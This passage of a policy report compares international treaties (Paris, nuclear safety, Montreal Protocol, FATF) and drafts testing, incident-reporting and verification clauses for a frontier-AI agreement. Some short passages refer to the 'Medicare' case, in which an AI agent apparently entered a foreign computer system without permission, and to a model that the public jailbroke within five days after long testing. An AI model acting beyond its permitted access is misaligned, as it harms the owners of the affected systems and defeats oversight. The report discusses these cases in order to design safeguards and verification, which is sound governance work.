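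The Convention does well on the coverage test despite uneven attendance, because none of the 13 countries that filed no report has a nuclear power plant. The review therefore covered every party that has one, although China filed its report late. Iran is a more important absence, because it has a nuclear power plant at Bushehr and is not a party.

It is harder to establish whether the reviews make plants safer, and Japan is a discouraging example. The Convention requires appropriate steps to separate the nuclear regulator from any body that promotes nuclear power. Japan's regulator was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. Japan kept this arrangement through the four review meetings held before the Fukushima accident of March 2011, and created an independent regulator in 2012. Other governments could ask about the arrangement but had no authority to decide that Japan's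 steps were not appropriate.

After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed amending the Convention to require operators to build new plants to a higher standard and upgrade existing ones. The United States and others opposed the amendment. In 2015 the parties settled for the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which contains similar principles but is not binding and calls only for "reasonably practicable" improvements to existing plants. The parties reaffirmed it in 2026. The Convention therefore has a regular review but, even after a major accident, no mechanism that requires safety standards to rise over time.

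### Montreal: fixed cuts, with exceptions that others approve

The Montreal Protocol allows for national circumstances more precisely than Paris or the nuclear convention. It set dates and percentage cuts from a base year for each group of ozone-depleting chemicals. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals got ten more years to comply. In 1990 the parties created a fund, paid for by richer members, to cover those countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes. China then joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion in support.

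Each country could choose how to make the cuts, for example by taxing the chemicals, banning them or giving factories quotas. But it could not decide for itself that its circumstances justified missing a deadline.

The Montreal Protocol required developed countries to stop using methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, by 2005, except for critical uses without a practical alternative. American farmers, especially strawberry growers, said they had no good substitute. The United States had to apply for an exemption each year, which a technical committee reviewed before the treaty's parties decided. For 2005, the parties allowed the United States about 37 percent of its 1991 level. By 2016 the exemption for American farmers and food producers had fallen below 1 percent of that level, and the government then stopped applying. The process was slow and political, but it gave the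 United States extra time without letting it set its own deadline.

Besides banning trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, the treaty lets its parties tighten the cuts for chemicals already on the list by a two-thirds vote, which binds all of them without a new round of ratification. This is a much stronger way to tighten commitments over time than the Paris Agreement's, under which each government decides how far its next plan will go.

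Membership of the Montreal Protocol grew from 24 countries in 1987 to every member of the United Nations, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. Developed countries phased out CFCs, the best-known of the chemicals it controls, by 1995, and the rest of the world did so by 2010. The ozone layer is slowly recovering, and a 2022 UN scientific assessment expected it to return to its 1980 state around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

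There has been at least one serious breach. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since 2012. Nobody was supposed to be making it by then, so any new production was clearly a violation. Scientists used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

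### The Financial Action Task Force: soft law with a price

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) shows that ignoring a standard can harm a country even when the standard is not legally binding. The G7 set up the FATF in 1989, and it now has about 40 members. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to its 40 recommendations on matters such as how banks check their customers and what the police can do with the information.

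The introduction to the recommendations says that countries cannot all take identical measures and calls for "measures adapted to their particular circumstances". A government can apply lighter rules to a business that carries little risk, but it has to assess the risk first and be able to justify its conclusion. Evaluators from other countries then examine whether the country's laws meet the standard and whether they work in practice.

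If the gaps are serious, the FATF can put the country on a public "grey list" and agree with it on a plan to fix them. Members should take stronger measures against countries on a much shorter "black list". The FATF cannot fine anyone. Listing hurts a country mainly because banks and investors treat business with it as riskier. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of its GDP. This estimate is uncertain, since countries with weak financial controls often have other problems that put investors off.

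South Africa's response is more direct evidence that governments care about being listed. After a poor evaluation in 2021, its parliament changed several laws in late 2022 to try to avoid a listing. The FATF grey-listed it anyway in February 2023, with a plan of 22 actions. South Africa completed them and came off the list in October 2025, along with Nigeria, Mozambique and Burkina Faso.

The FATF has been better at changing laws than at reducing crime. In 2022 it reported that 76 percent of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 percent in 2012. But many still struggled to prosecute large cross-border cases or to stop criminals from hiding behind anonymous companies. A government under pressure to get off a list will naturally favor passing laws, because evaluators can confirm a new law more easily than they can confirm that money launderers are being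 caught.

### What a larger sample of treaties shows

These four cases were chosen for their differences, so they are a weak basis for a general rule. Steven Hoffman and colleagues looked for a general rule in a much larger body of research. The title of their 2022 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* is its main finding: *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*.

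Mathieu Poirier, one of the paper's co-authors, describes the method in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* The team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. About 82 of these gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies. The analysis covered 53 treaties. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. In the other fields (environment, human rights, humanitarian law, maritime affairs and security), the team found no significant effect in the intended direction.

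The exception outside trade and finance was treaties with enforcement mechanisms, which the researchers defined as specific consequences that a court, committee or other legal authority could impose, such as a financial sanction or expulsion from a treaty body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results, according to *Most existing international treaties do not work*, a summary from Global Strategy Lab, the research centre that Hoffman and Poirier led. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement mechanisms. One plausible reason is that a country that loses out can retaliate without waiting for a court, for instance by raising its own tariffs.

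The findings seem to count against the Paris Agreement and the nuclear convention, because both rely on transparency and review, but there are good reasons not to treat the findings as conclusive about either.

Governments decide which treaties get enforcement mechanisms, so the doubt that Downs and colleagues raised about compliance records applies here too. Treaties with sanctions might do better because their members were more committed from the start, and a meta-analysis of existing treaties cannot easily separate the effect of that commitment from the effect of the sanctions.

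Finding no significant effect also does not show that there is none. The team divided 82 studies among several fields and types of mechanism, so some comparisons must have rested on few treaties. An average can also hide a great success, such as the Montreal Protocol among environmental treaties.

Poirier mentions that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human rights ratings and more child labour, but almost every country has ratified that treaty, so there are hardly any non-members to compare its members with. The political scientist Christopher Fariss has also argued that human rights monitors have become stricter over time, so a country's rating can fall while its conduct improves.

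The team's protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, listed comparisons by field, enforcement, number of countries and study design in advance, which makes it less likely that the researchers picked out a striking result afterwards. They also acknowledge that the quality and breadth of the evidence must improve. Their result on enforcement is best read as a reason to doubt that reporting alone will be enough, not as proof that reporting is useless.

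Two less prominent findings are relevant to summits. Treaties among about five or fewer countries seemed to do better than those with hundreds of members. Hoffman writes that studies of longer-term effects found much smaller effects after ratification and none after a treaty came into force. Poirier suggests that the publicity and contacts that come with negotiations may produce much of the effect. That would partly support the defenders of Bletchley, where the summit prompted several governments to open safety institutes, but it would also mean that a summit's effect tends to fade.

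### Which features made discretion workable?

The table compares how the four agreements combine discretion with other features.

| Agreement | What a government can decide | Common baseline | Regular review | Ratchet | Cost of falling short or staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | The content of its plan | File a plan, report emissions | Expert reviews, and a joint review every five years | Each plan should exceed the last | Criticism |
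| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Which steps are appropriate | Take steps and report on them | Questions from other parties every three years | None that is binding | Criticism |
| Montreal Protocol | How to make the cuts | Fixed cuts and dates | Yearly data and regular scientific assessments | Parties can vote for faster cuts | No trade in the chemicals with members |
| FATF | How to meet the standard, given its risks | 40 recommendations | Evaluations by other countries | Revised standards and action plans | Public listing and more cautious banks |

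All four have regular reviews, so reviews cannot explain why some did better. They are probably still necessary, since nobody could grant an exemption or list a country without information about it. The clearer difference is that Montreal and the FATF set a baseline for conduct, while the other two mainly set one for procedure, so a country can file every report on time under Paris and still plan to do very little.

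Under the Montreal Protocol and the FATF standards, governments also don't make the final judgement about their own national circumstances. The United States had to persuade other countries that its strawberry growers needed more time, and South Africa had to persuade evaluators that its reforms were sufficient. Both governments had discretion, but the other countries and the evaluators could reject their case.

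A process for strengthening commitments over time seems to help only if the decision isn't left to each government alone. The Paris Agreement has had such a process since 2015, but Tandon and Keating report that no G20 country had strengthened its 2030 target in the latest round. Members of the Montreal Protocol could vote together on faster cuts, so each knew that its competitors would face them too.

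Hoffman's results and the four cases both suggest that the consequences of staying out matter most for reluctant countries. The FATF example shows that imposing such consequences does not require a treaty or a court. But the Montreal Protocol used funding as well as threats, and the funding may have mattered more for China and India. A government that cannot afford to comply needs help, since a penalty would only make it poorer.

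Problems that are easier to solve might also attract stricter rules. CFCs were a small part of the economy and chemical companies soon had substitutes, while fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy. If the Paris Agreement had included Montreal's trade restrictions, many countries might never have joined. The features above probably helped, but they would not have produced the same results everywhere.

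### Where the comparisons with frontier AI fail

Frontier AI, like the CFC industry, has few producers. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs in the 1980s, and rules in a handful of countries could cover most of the rest. However, DuPont could make money from substitutes for CFCs. A company that gives up a dangerous AI model has no obvious substitute to sell, because the abilities that make a model dangerous are often the ones customers pay for. For instance, a model that can find flaws in a client's software can also find them for an attacker.

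The FATF's method has a different weakness, which is that it puts less pressure on countries with major financial centres. It works because most countries need access to banks in places like New York and London. The FATF's evaluators found in 2016 that the United States did not comply with the standard on identifying the owners of companies, but the country never went on the grey list. A similar list for frontier AI would put the least pressure on the countries where the main developers are based. It might still deter a smaller country from using lax rules to attract developers, since that country would need foreign chips and customers.

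The other agreements also deal with things that outsiders can see or measure. A nuclear power plant is a large building that stays in place for decades. CFC-11 shows up in air samples, and analysts can estimate a country's carbon emissions from the fuel it burns. Emissions are measured in tonnes, so anyone can add up the pledges and compare them with the goal. AI risk has no accepted unit, and a company can run a dangerous model in its own offices without leaving any trace abroad. In the Medicare case, even OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach in its own records.

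All four agreements work slowly, which is a problem when comparing them with AI. The next nuclear safety review is in April 2029, and the worldwide end of CFCs came 23 years after the Montreal Protocol was signed. If governments had started a five-year cycle like the Paris Agreement's at the Bletchley summit, the first plans would be due for replacement in November 2028. But within 17 months of the 2025 deadline for publishing their safety frameworks, four leading AI companies had weakened or voided their promises to pause. The companies could have made those promises and gone back on them between two five-year reviews.

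Military value may be the hardest difference to overcome, because governments have usually left military activities out of such agreements. The nuclear convention covers only civil power plants on land. Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable* reports that armed forces produce an estimated 5.5 percent of global emissions but are exempt from mandatory reporting under the Paris Agreement.

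Even a purely civil agreement can break down in a war. At the 2026 nuclear review, one party reported that it could only partly meet its obligations because it had lost control of a plant in an armed conflict, a problem that peer review could not solve. The *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) blames Russia's presence at the Zaporizhzhia plant for preventing Ukraine from regulating it effectively.

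A military exemption did limited damage in these agreements because naval reactors are separate from power stations, and tanks produce only a small share of emissions. It would do more damage in an agreement on frontier AI because the same model can serve both a bank and an army. A government could exempt a whole training run by describing it as defence work.

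## What would a binding agreement on frontier AI have to contain?

A binding agreement on frontier AI would have to define which models and developers it covers, what every country must do about them and by when, who judges whether a country has complied, and what happens if it has not. It would also need a quick way to change its technical rules, because any figure negotiators write into it will soon be out of date. Countries could still choose their own laws and regulators.

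### Which systems and developers would it cover?

Only states would be parties to such a treaty, but it would mostly have to change what companies do, so it has to specify which companies each state is responsible for. Assigning companies by headquarters alone would leave a gap, since a developer can rent chips abroad and train its model there. The simplest solution is to make both the country where the company is headquartered and the country where it trains the model responsible.

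*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, is the most detailed published draft and goes further. It proposes halting progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it is safe to build. If a company in one country hired someone in a second country to operate chips in a third for prohibited research, all three governments would have a duty to stop the work.

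The treaty would also have to cover governments' own projects, as well as models that companies use only internally. A complete military exemption would be easy to abuse. Scher and colleagues would instead apply the same limits to military data centres but make the checks there less intrusive, with more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors.

Models that people have already downloaded are harder to cover, and the draft limits only how much further training anyone may give them.

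Most proposals would regulate chips and training runs more than companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight of these proposals. Four would require an authority's approval before a training run, but only two would license developers or users.

### Where should the duties begin, and why does the threshold go out of date?

Ideally, duties would begin when a model becomes able to do something dangerous, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon. But Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Lawmakers have therefore used the total number of calculations in training as a stand-in. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk, while the threshold in California's law is 10²⁶.

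Such figures soon become outdated because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a median estimate of about a tenth, but describes its method as quite unreliable because it had so little data. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates ranging from a third to a sixtieth.

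The differences greatly affect how long a treaty's limit on training compute would work. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁵ operations to train today and the treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴. If the requirement falls threefold a year, then after about two years developers could reach that ability without breaking the ban. At tenfold it would take one year, and at 60-fold about seven months.

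The cost of using an ability falls quickly too. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026, for the research group Epoch AI) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the same rate applied to a cyberattack that takes $1 million worth of AI today, the attack would cost about $77,000 in a year and $5,900 in two years. A treaty that covered only large, rich organisations would then miss most of the people able to launch it.

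This estimate covers the price of running models, so it does not show how far a training threshold should fall. The price of achieving a given score falls about 75-fold a year when the score is first reached, but less than fivefold a year two years later. The early rate is more worrying for a treaty because the abilities governments most want to control will usually be new.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found a much slower decline. Adjusted for quality, the posted prices of AI services fell by only about half each year, and the price per completed task stopped falling because newer models use far more text to reason through an answer. Both results can be right, since they measure different things. Zhu's better reflects what customers pay, but a treaty has to consider the cheapest way for someone to do harm, which is closer to what Epoch AI measured.

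Developers can also get around a training threshold without any general progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how they can let a finished model reason for longer, train a small model on a large one's answers, or train an existing model further, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing used in the original training. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the threshold rules it compared imposes a duty based on the computing used to run a model.

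Companies have proposed a different measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits based partly on "pretraining loss", which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. They would not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but thought the measure had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could differ widely in how dangerous they are.

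A limit on loss could become outdated just as suddenly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. If negotiators had set a limit in 2025 that they expected developers to reach in seven years, OpenAI would now be on course to reach it in about one year.

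A treaty therefore needs more than one measure. It could use computing power to decide which models need testing, since a developer knows roughly in advance how much a model will use, and use the test results to decide what happens next. It could also cover any smaller model that does well enough on a short list of tests, which would catch some of the models that fall below the computing threshold.

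### What would the minimum duty look like?

The signatories at Bletchley resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". The clause below turns those words into a duty. It is an illustration written for this report, not a government proposal, and its figures are placeholders.

A binding agreement could cover any model whose training used more than 10²⁵ operations or that reaches a score listed in an annex. Each country would have to ensure that an independent evaluator tests every covered model trained on its territory, or trained abroad by a developer based there, before the developer uses it for anything else, including internally. The country would have to send the results to the agreement's secretariat within 14 days of the end of the test. If the model reached a danger level listed in a second annex, the country would have to ensure that nobody under its jurisdiction used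 it from 72 hours after the end of the test until the evaluator confirmed that its safeguards met the standard in that annex. A technical panel would decide whether a country had complied. If the country did not correct a breach within 30 days of that decision, the other countries would have to keep new covered models by its developers off their markets until it did.

The first paragraph covers "identify", the second and third cover "understand", and the fourth covers "act". The test result triggers the country's duty to act through its developers, and the Panel's judgement of what is appropriate replaces each government's own.

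If a test ended on 1 March and found that a model had reached a danger level, the model would have to be out of use by 4 March, and the results would be due by 15 March. A government that did nothing would be in breach on 4 March and could not cite national circumstances to justify waiting. The clause would pass the breach test, although the Panel would need access to the test records to do its job.

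The clause would still leave many choices to each country. One could carry it out through a new statute, another through licences or a decree. The regulator could be a safety institute, an existing ministry or a new agency. Each government could set its own fines, decide whether public or private evaluators do the testing, and adopt stricter rules than the treaty requires. A country with no frontier developers would have almost nothing to do until it had one, so what the clause requires in practice would depend on national circumstances even though its text doesn't mention them.

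Countries would no longer decide whether to test, what counts as dangerous or whether to respond. The definition of dangerous would be the hardest to negotiate. Most companies have not managed to define precise danger levels even for themselves, and Annex B would need levels that rival governments could accept. Governments might start with one or two kinds of danger, such as biological weapons, and add others later.

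### When would a country have to warn others?

A separate clause on incidents would have to define them broadly enough to include near misses. For example, it could count any case in which an AI system enters a computer system abroad without permission, even if it does no damage. Under a narrower definition, a developer could decide that a breach like the one at Medicare was too minor to report.

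The warning should go directly to the affected country as well as to the developer's own government, through a contact point staffed around the clock. A first notice could be due within 72 hours of discovery, even if the company knows very little, and a full account within 30 days. Companies could avoid a deadline that starts at discovery by not looking for problems, so the treaty would also have to require developers to monitor their agents while they run.

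The number of reports should be manageable. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites a public database that lists 370 AI incidents worldwide in 2025, about one a day, with 211 attributed to malicious actors. The true number is probably much higher, but most incidents do not cross a border.

Companies might still hide incidents if reporting them led to heavy fines. Governments could reduce penalties for prompt reports and keep technical details confidential until the flaw is fixed.

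### Who could change the rules?

Negotiators can put the figures for these clauses in annexes that are easier to amend, because ratifying every change would take far too long.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a technical change recommended by the executive council takes effect for all members unless one objects within 90 days. As with the Montreal Protocol's two-thirds vote, governments accept the procedure when they ratify the treaty, so they do not have to ratify each later change. Each country would still have to keep its own law up to date, most simply by passing a statute that refers to the annex "as amended".

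Scher and colleagues would also let the director-general of their proposed technical body change a training threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's governing council approved it. An expert could then respond to a sudden discovery without gaining lasting control over an industry.

Another option is to lower the threshold automatically, for example to a third of its previous level each year, unless the parties vote to stop. Parties that wanted a weaker rule would then have to win a vote, whereas under a fixed threshold they benefit from delay. The formula could still be wrong, and if it lowered the threshold too quickly, evaluators would waste time on harmless models.

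Updating a computing threshold cannot keep it useful forever. Lowering the threshold subjects more developers to the rules, and *The Closing Window* warns that governing AI through computing power would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training, which is the most controversial part of their draft.

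### What would happen after a breach, and what would members gain?

A government accused of a minor breach should have to explain itself by a deadline, since many such breaches will be mistakes. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a government that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a similar reply. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the council can order closer monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions.

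As a last resort, the draft authorises "protective actions" against a country or group trying to build superintelligence. These range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. The stated rationale is that explicit terms make deterrence clearer and allow the treaty to set limits, such as a ban on occupying territory. However, a strike on a nuclear power's data centre could start a war. A government would need far better evidence to justify a strike than a trade measure, and might well have to act before that evidence was conclusive.

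The draft also lacks a reliable way to enforce the agreement between the two main powers, the United States and China, where enforcement matters most. They are initially the only members of its council, which can make decisions only by consensus, so either could block a finding that it had broken the agreement or a surprise inspection on its own territory. To enforce the treaty against each other, they would have to rely on their own intelligence agencies and their right to take protective actions.

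The market ban in the illustrative clause is milder, and a panel of experts would decide whether it applies. But it would also hurt the countries that impose it. If the United States were in breach, other countries would lose access to new American models, which many of their businesses rely on. They might hesitate to impose the ban, and American officials would know that. Still, a ban on new models is a more believable threat than a ban on all models, because customers could keep using the models they already have.

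Benefits reserved for members attract countries to the treaty and give them something to lose. In Scher and colleagues' draft, only members may run large clusters of AI chips. Chip sales between members are normally approved, while sales to outsiders are normally refused. Countries without an AI industry may care more about help with testing. In the Call for Control, the President of Finland and other leaders ask governments to ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. A treaty could give members a right to such expertise and evaluation, and to early access to incident warnings.

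Such benefits must be valuable enough to matter without keeping poorer countries out. A government that wants to join but lacks the means to comply should get time and money, as under the Montreal Protocol.

### How could a country suspend its duties or leave?

If one country seriously breaks a treaty, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets others suspend it in some circumstances, including when the breach radically changes every party's position. That would probably be true if a major power secretly trained a model far above an agreed limit. But negotiators would do well to write their own suspension terms, which could require a country to give its reasons, limit a suspension to a few months and keep the duty to report incidents in force throughout. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, alleging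 American non-compliance. The treaty has since expired.

Leaving out an exit clause would not necessarily make an agreement stronger. Under the Vienna Convention, a country generally cannot leave a treaty that has no such clause, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Many governments would refuse to sign such a treaty, and one that signed and later felt trapped may break it.

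Finke recommends letting a country leave with four months' notice after "extraordinary events", such as an outsider suddenly obtaining enough chips to catch up with the members. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could leave and respond before the outsider had finished building one.

Scher and colleagues would require a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving the treaty and, during that time, to hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. They are mainly worried about a member that builds up its AI industry under the treaty and then leaves to race ahead.

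Each solution makes the other danger worse. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and four months is a large part of that lead, so the remaining members would have little time to react to a departure. But a great power is unlikely to sign a treaty it can leave only by giving up its data centres, and it is hard to see who would make it give them up once it had decided to leave. A long notice period with continued inspections seems more realistic, perhaps shortened if the members agree that an outsider is catching up.

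### How ambitious should it be?

The table compares the two published proposals with a narrower treaty limited to the testing and incident clauses described above.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke | Testing and incident reports only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Halt progress towards superintelligence | Limit AI development until countries agree how to continue safely | Find dangerous models and warn other countries |
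| Main duty | No training above 10²⁴ operations, approval needed from 10²², and limits on research | No training above a computing cap, which rises in steps | Test covered models, withdraw dangerous ones, report incidents |
| Who decides on changes | The United States and China, each with a veto | The parties, based on proposals from a new organisation | The parties, for example by a two-thirds vote |
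| Duration | Unlimited, with a review every three years | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | Unlimited, with yearly reviews of the annexes |
| Exit | 12 months' notice and loss of large chip clusters | Four months' notice after extraordinary events | For example, six months' notice |

Scher and colleagues' draft would do most to prevent a catastrophe if countries obeyed it. Its ban starts below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could exempt safe activities such as work on medical technology or self-driving cars.

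Critics can fairly object that the treaty would entrench the two leading powers. The United States and China could amend it between themselves, and the amendment would bind every member. Other members could only make recommendations and attend the review conferences. Even a sale of chipmaking equipment from one member to another would need the approval of both powers, so a country without a chip industry might never be allowed to build one.

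The authors reply that no agreement can work without these two countries, that a small council can act quickly and that it could admit more members. They also think the present race would concentrate power much more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people controlling a superintelligent system. This is a good argument for giving both powers a veto over weaker limits, but it doesn't explain why they should be able to rewrite everyone else's duties. Requiring a majority of the other members to approve amendments would answer much of the objection without slowing down emergency decisions.

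The draft may also be out of date. It mainly controls training because it assumes that existing models are safe enough to run. Its authors thought this was broadly true in August 2025, but warned that once a model could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, an agreement would have to control its use as well. Companies have since released far more capable models.

None of the weapons and environmental treaties Finke examined sets conditions for ending once it has achieved its aim. He would therefore set up an organisation to propose conditions for ending the limits on AI during the agreement's first five years. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society.

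The main drawback of his plan is the loss of benefits while the cap is in force, including economic growth and perhaps medical advances. He replies that a cap on computing would slow AI progress without stopping it, because developers would keep improving their data and methods. The cap would also rise in steps as countries became better prepared.

But the more convincing this reply is, the less protection the cap provides. If the computing needed for a given ability fell threefold every year, then after five years a developer under an unchanged cap could match what a training run 243 times the size of the cap can do today. If it fell tenfold every year, the figure would be 100,000 times. Progress would probably be slower without large experiments, but the parties could not rely on that, so they would have to lower the cap regularly to keep its effect constant.

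It would also be hard to write conditions that developers could not meet on paper without meeting them in practice. Finke cites a system that went through 3,000 hours of testing without any tester getting harmful answers to all ten questions in a set. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. The proposal's deadline is another problem. The agreement ends if the parties cannot agree on either conditions or an extension, so a country that wanted the limits gone could refuse both and wait.

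A treaty on testing and incident reports would be much less burdensome than either plan. It would let companies train models of any size, and it would not require foreign inspectors to monitor every large chip cluster. The obvious objection is that it would do too little, because it would not slow a race and the tests might come too late for a model that was already dangerous during training. For this reason, Scher and colleagues argue that governments have to halt development before anyone trains such a model.

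The treaty's defenders could reply that the duty to withdraw a dangerous model goes well beyond anything the United States and China have accepted together. Tests at fixed points during training would also catch some dangers earlier. In a case like Medicare, the treaty would have required a direct warning to Australia within 72 hours of the discovery and, if it covered the agent's model, a test before the agent's first internal use.

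The choice depends largely on how one expects a catastrophe to begin. If smaller accidents are likely to come first, a testing treaty would help governments notice them and gather evidence for stricter limits. If the first serious failure could be irreversible, that evidence would come too late, and only a limit on training would help.

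## Could countries check whether others comply?

Countries could check compliance with a treaty on testing and incident reports fairly well with existing methods, but they could not yet verify a cap on training well enough to satisfy a suspicious rival. Researchers have worked out how checks on a training cap might work, and some expect that a few years of serious effort would make them usable, but the pilots so far are small.

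### Why trust depends on checking

A government will accept a burdensome duty only if it can see that its rivals comply too. Penalties must also be heavier when breaches are harder to detect. In the earlier example of three countries and a safety rule, a penalty of more than 2 units was enough to deter a breach, provided the others always noticed it. If they notice half of all breaches, the penalty must exceed 4 units, and if they notice one in ten, it must exceed 20. Few governments would impose a very heavy penalty on a major power, so weak checks limit what an agreement can require.

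Better checks can make new agreements possible. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that new ways of verifying missiles helped bring about the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles.

### Which duties can others check now?

| Duty | What others need to see | How well they can check it today |
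|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | The document and its date | Fully, though not whether the company follows it |
| Report incidents | When the developer found the problem and when it gave notice | Partly: the dates are easy to check once an incident comes to light |
| Let outsiders test a model | The results, and proof that the company then uses the same model | Partly: safety institutes test models, but cannot easily confirm what a company runs afterwards |
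| Keep training runs below a limit | What every large group of AI chips has been doing | Barely: satellites can find data centres but not show the work inside |

It is easier to prove that something happened than that it did not. A company can prove that it has a safety framework by publishing it. A government has to account for every large group of chips on its territory to prove that nobody there has trained a model above a limit. The duties that are easiest to check are also the least burdensome, so verification is weakest where governments have the most reason to cheat.

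Countries can only partly check whether incidents are being reported. Outsiders know how long OpenAI took to warn Australia about the Medicare breach because OpenAI supplied the dates. If it had kept quiet, Australia might never have found out. A reporting duty therefore needs a second source of information, such as employees who can safely go to a regulator.

Harack and colleagues rank whole agreements similarly. They think countries can already verify agreements to pool resources, for instance in a joint research project. They think countries cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect only limited verification of detailed rules on AI weapons. This is awkward for the United States and China, because their clearest common duty so far concerns military AI.

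### Six layers of checks

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of how to check large-scale AI work. They started from the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and interviewed 18 experts. Under their scheme, owners of large data centres would declare their chips and what they use them for. Inspectors would then have to establish that the declarations are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A failure on any of these would undermine the rest.

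Each of the six layers in the table could in principle cover all four.

| Layer | What it would establish | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which models, data and programs the chips ran | Versions that NVIDIA, Huawei and others have built or announced | Features that can withstand a hostile government, in the chips companies actually use |
| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | Small pilots | Designs that both sides have vetted, ways to interpret the data, and perhaps new network hardware |
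| Sensors such as power meters | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Ordinary sensors, and partial methods for re-running samples of the work | Good estimates of the power each job should need, and tamper-proof enclosures |
| Whistleblower programmes | Whether employees know of a violation | Precedents in other fields | Safe channels and regular contact with inspectors |
| Interviews with employees | Whether their accounts match the declarations | Precedents in other fields | An agreed, narrow range of questions |
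| National intelligence | Whether there are signs of hidden sites or undeclared work | Existing agencies | Little, but countries with weak agencies would depend on others |

With several layers, none has to be very good. If six independent layers each had a hypothetical 30 percent chance of catching a certain violation, there would be about an 88 percent chance that at least one would catch it (1 − 0.7⁶). Real layers would not be fully independent.

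Baker and colleagues think the three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, because large AI projects involve so many people. Google, for example, listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models. How much assurance these layers would provide is unclear, and it will shrink if AI takes over more of the work. They have less confidence in the three technical layers, which they expect a determined state could defeat until research makes substantial progress. Security features inside chips would reveal the most but could be the most expensive to fix. Replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

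Harack and colleagues think engineers could design and install devices outside the chips in perhaps as little as several months of focused work. They expect new features inside the chips to take several years, since manufacturers would have to design them and then sell enough of the new chips to matter.

These estimates assume that somebody makes the effort. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects under way in 2026. Amodo is building a system on one rack of NVIDIA chips that re-runs samples of work to check them. Lucid Computing, a startup, has a government-funded team attack its test equipment and publish what it finds, including failures. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips, but does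 not address hidden chips.

People in the industry do not consider this enough. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the world lacks the tools to slow frontier AI deliberately and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. In November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries would still require further research and testing. So far, little of the five years of serious effort has taken place.

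### A guarantee attached to every chip

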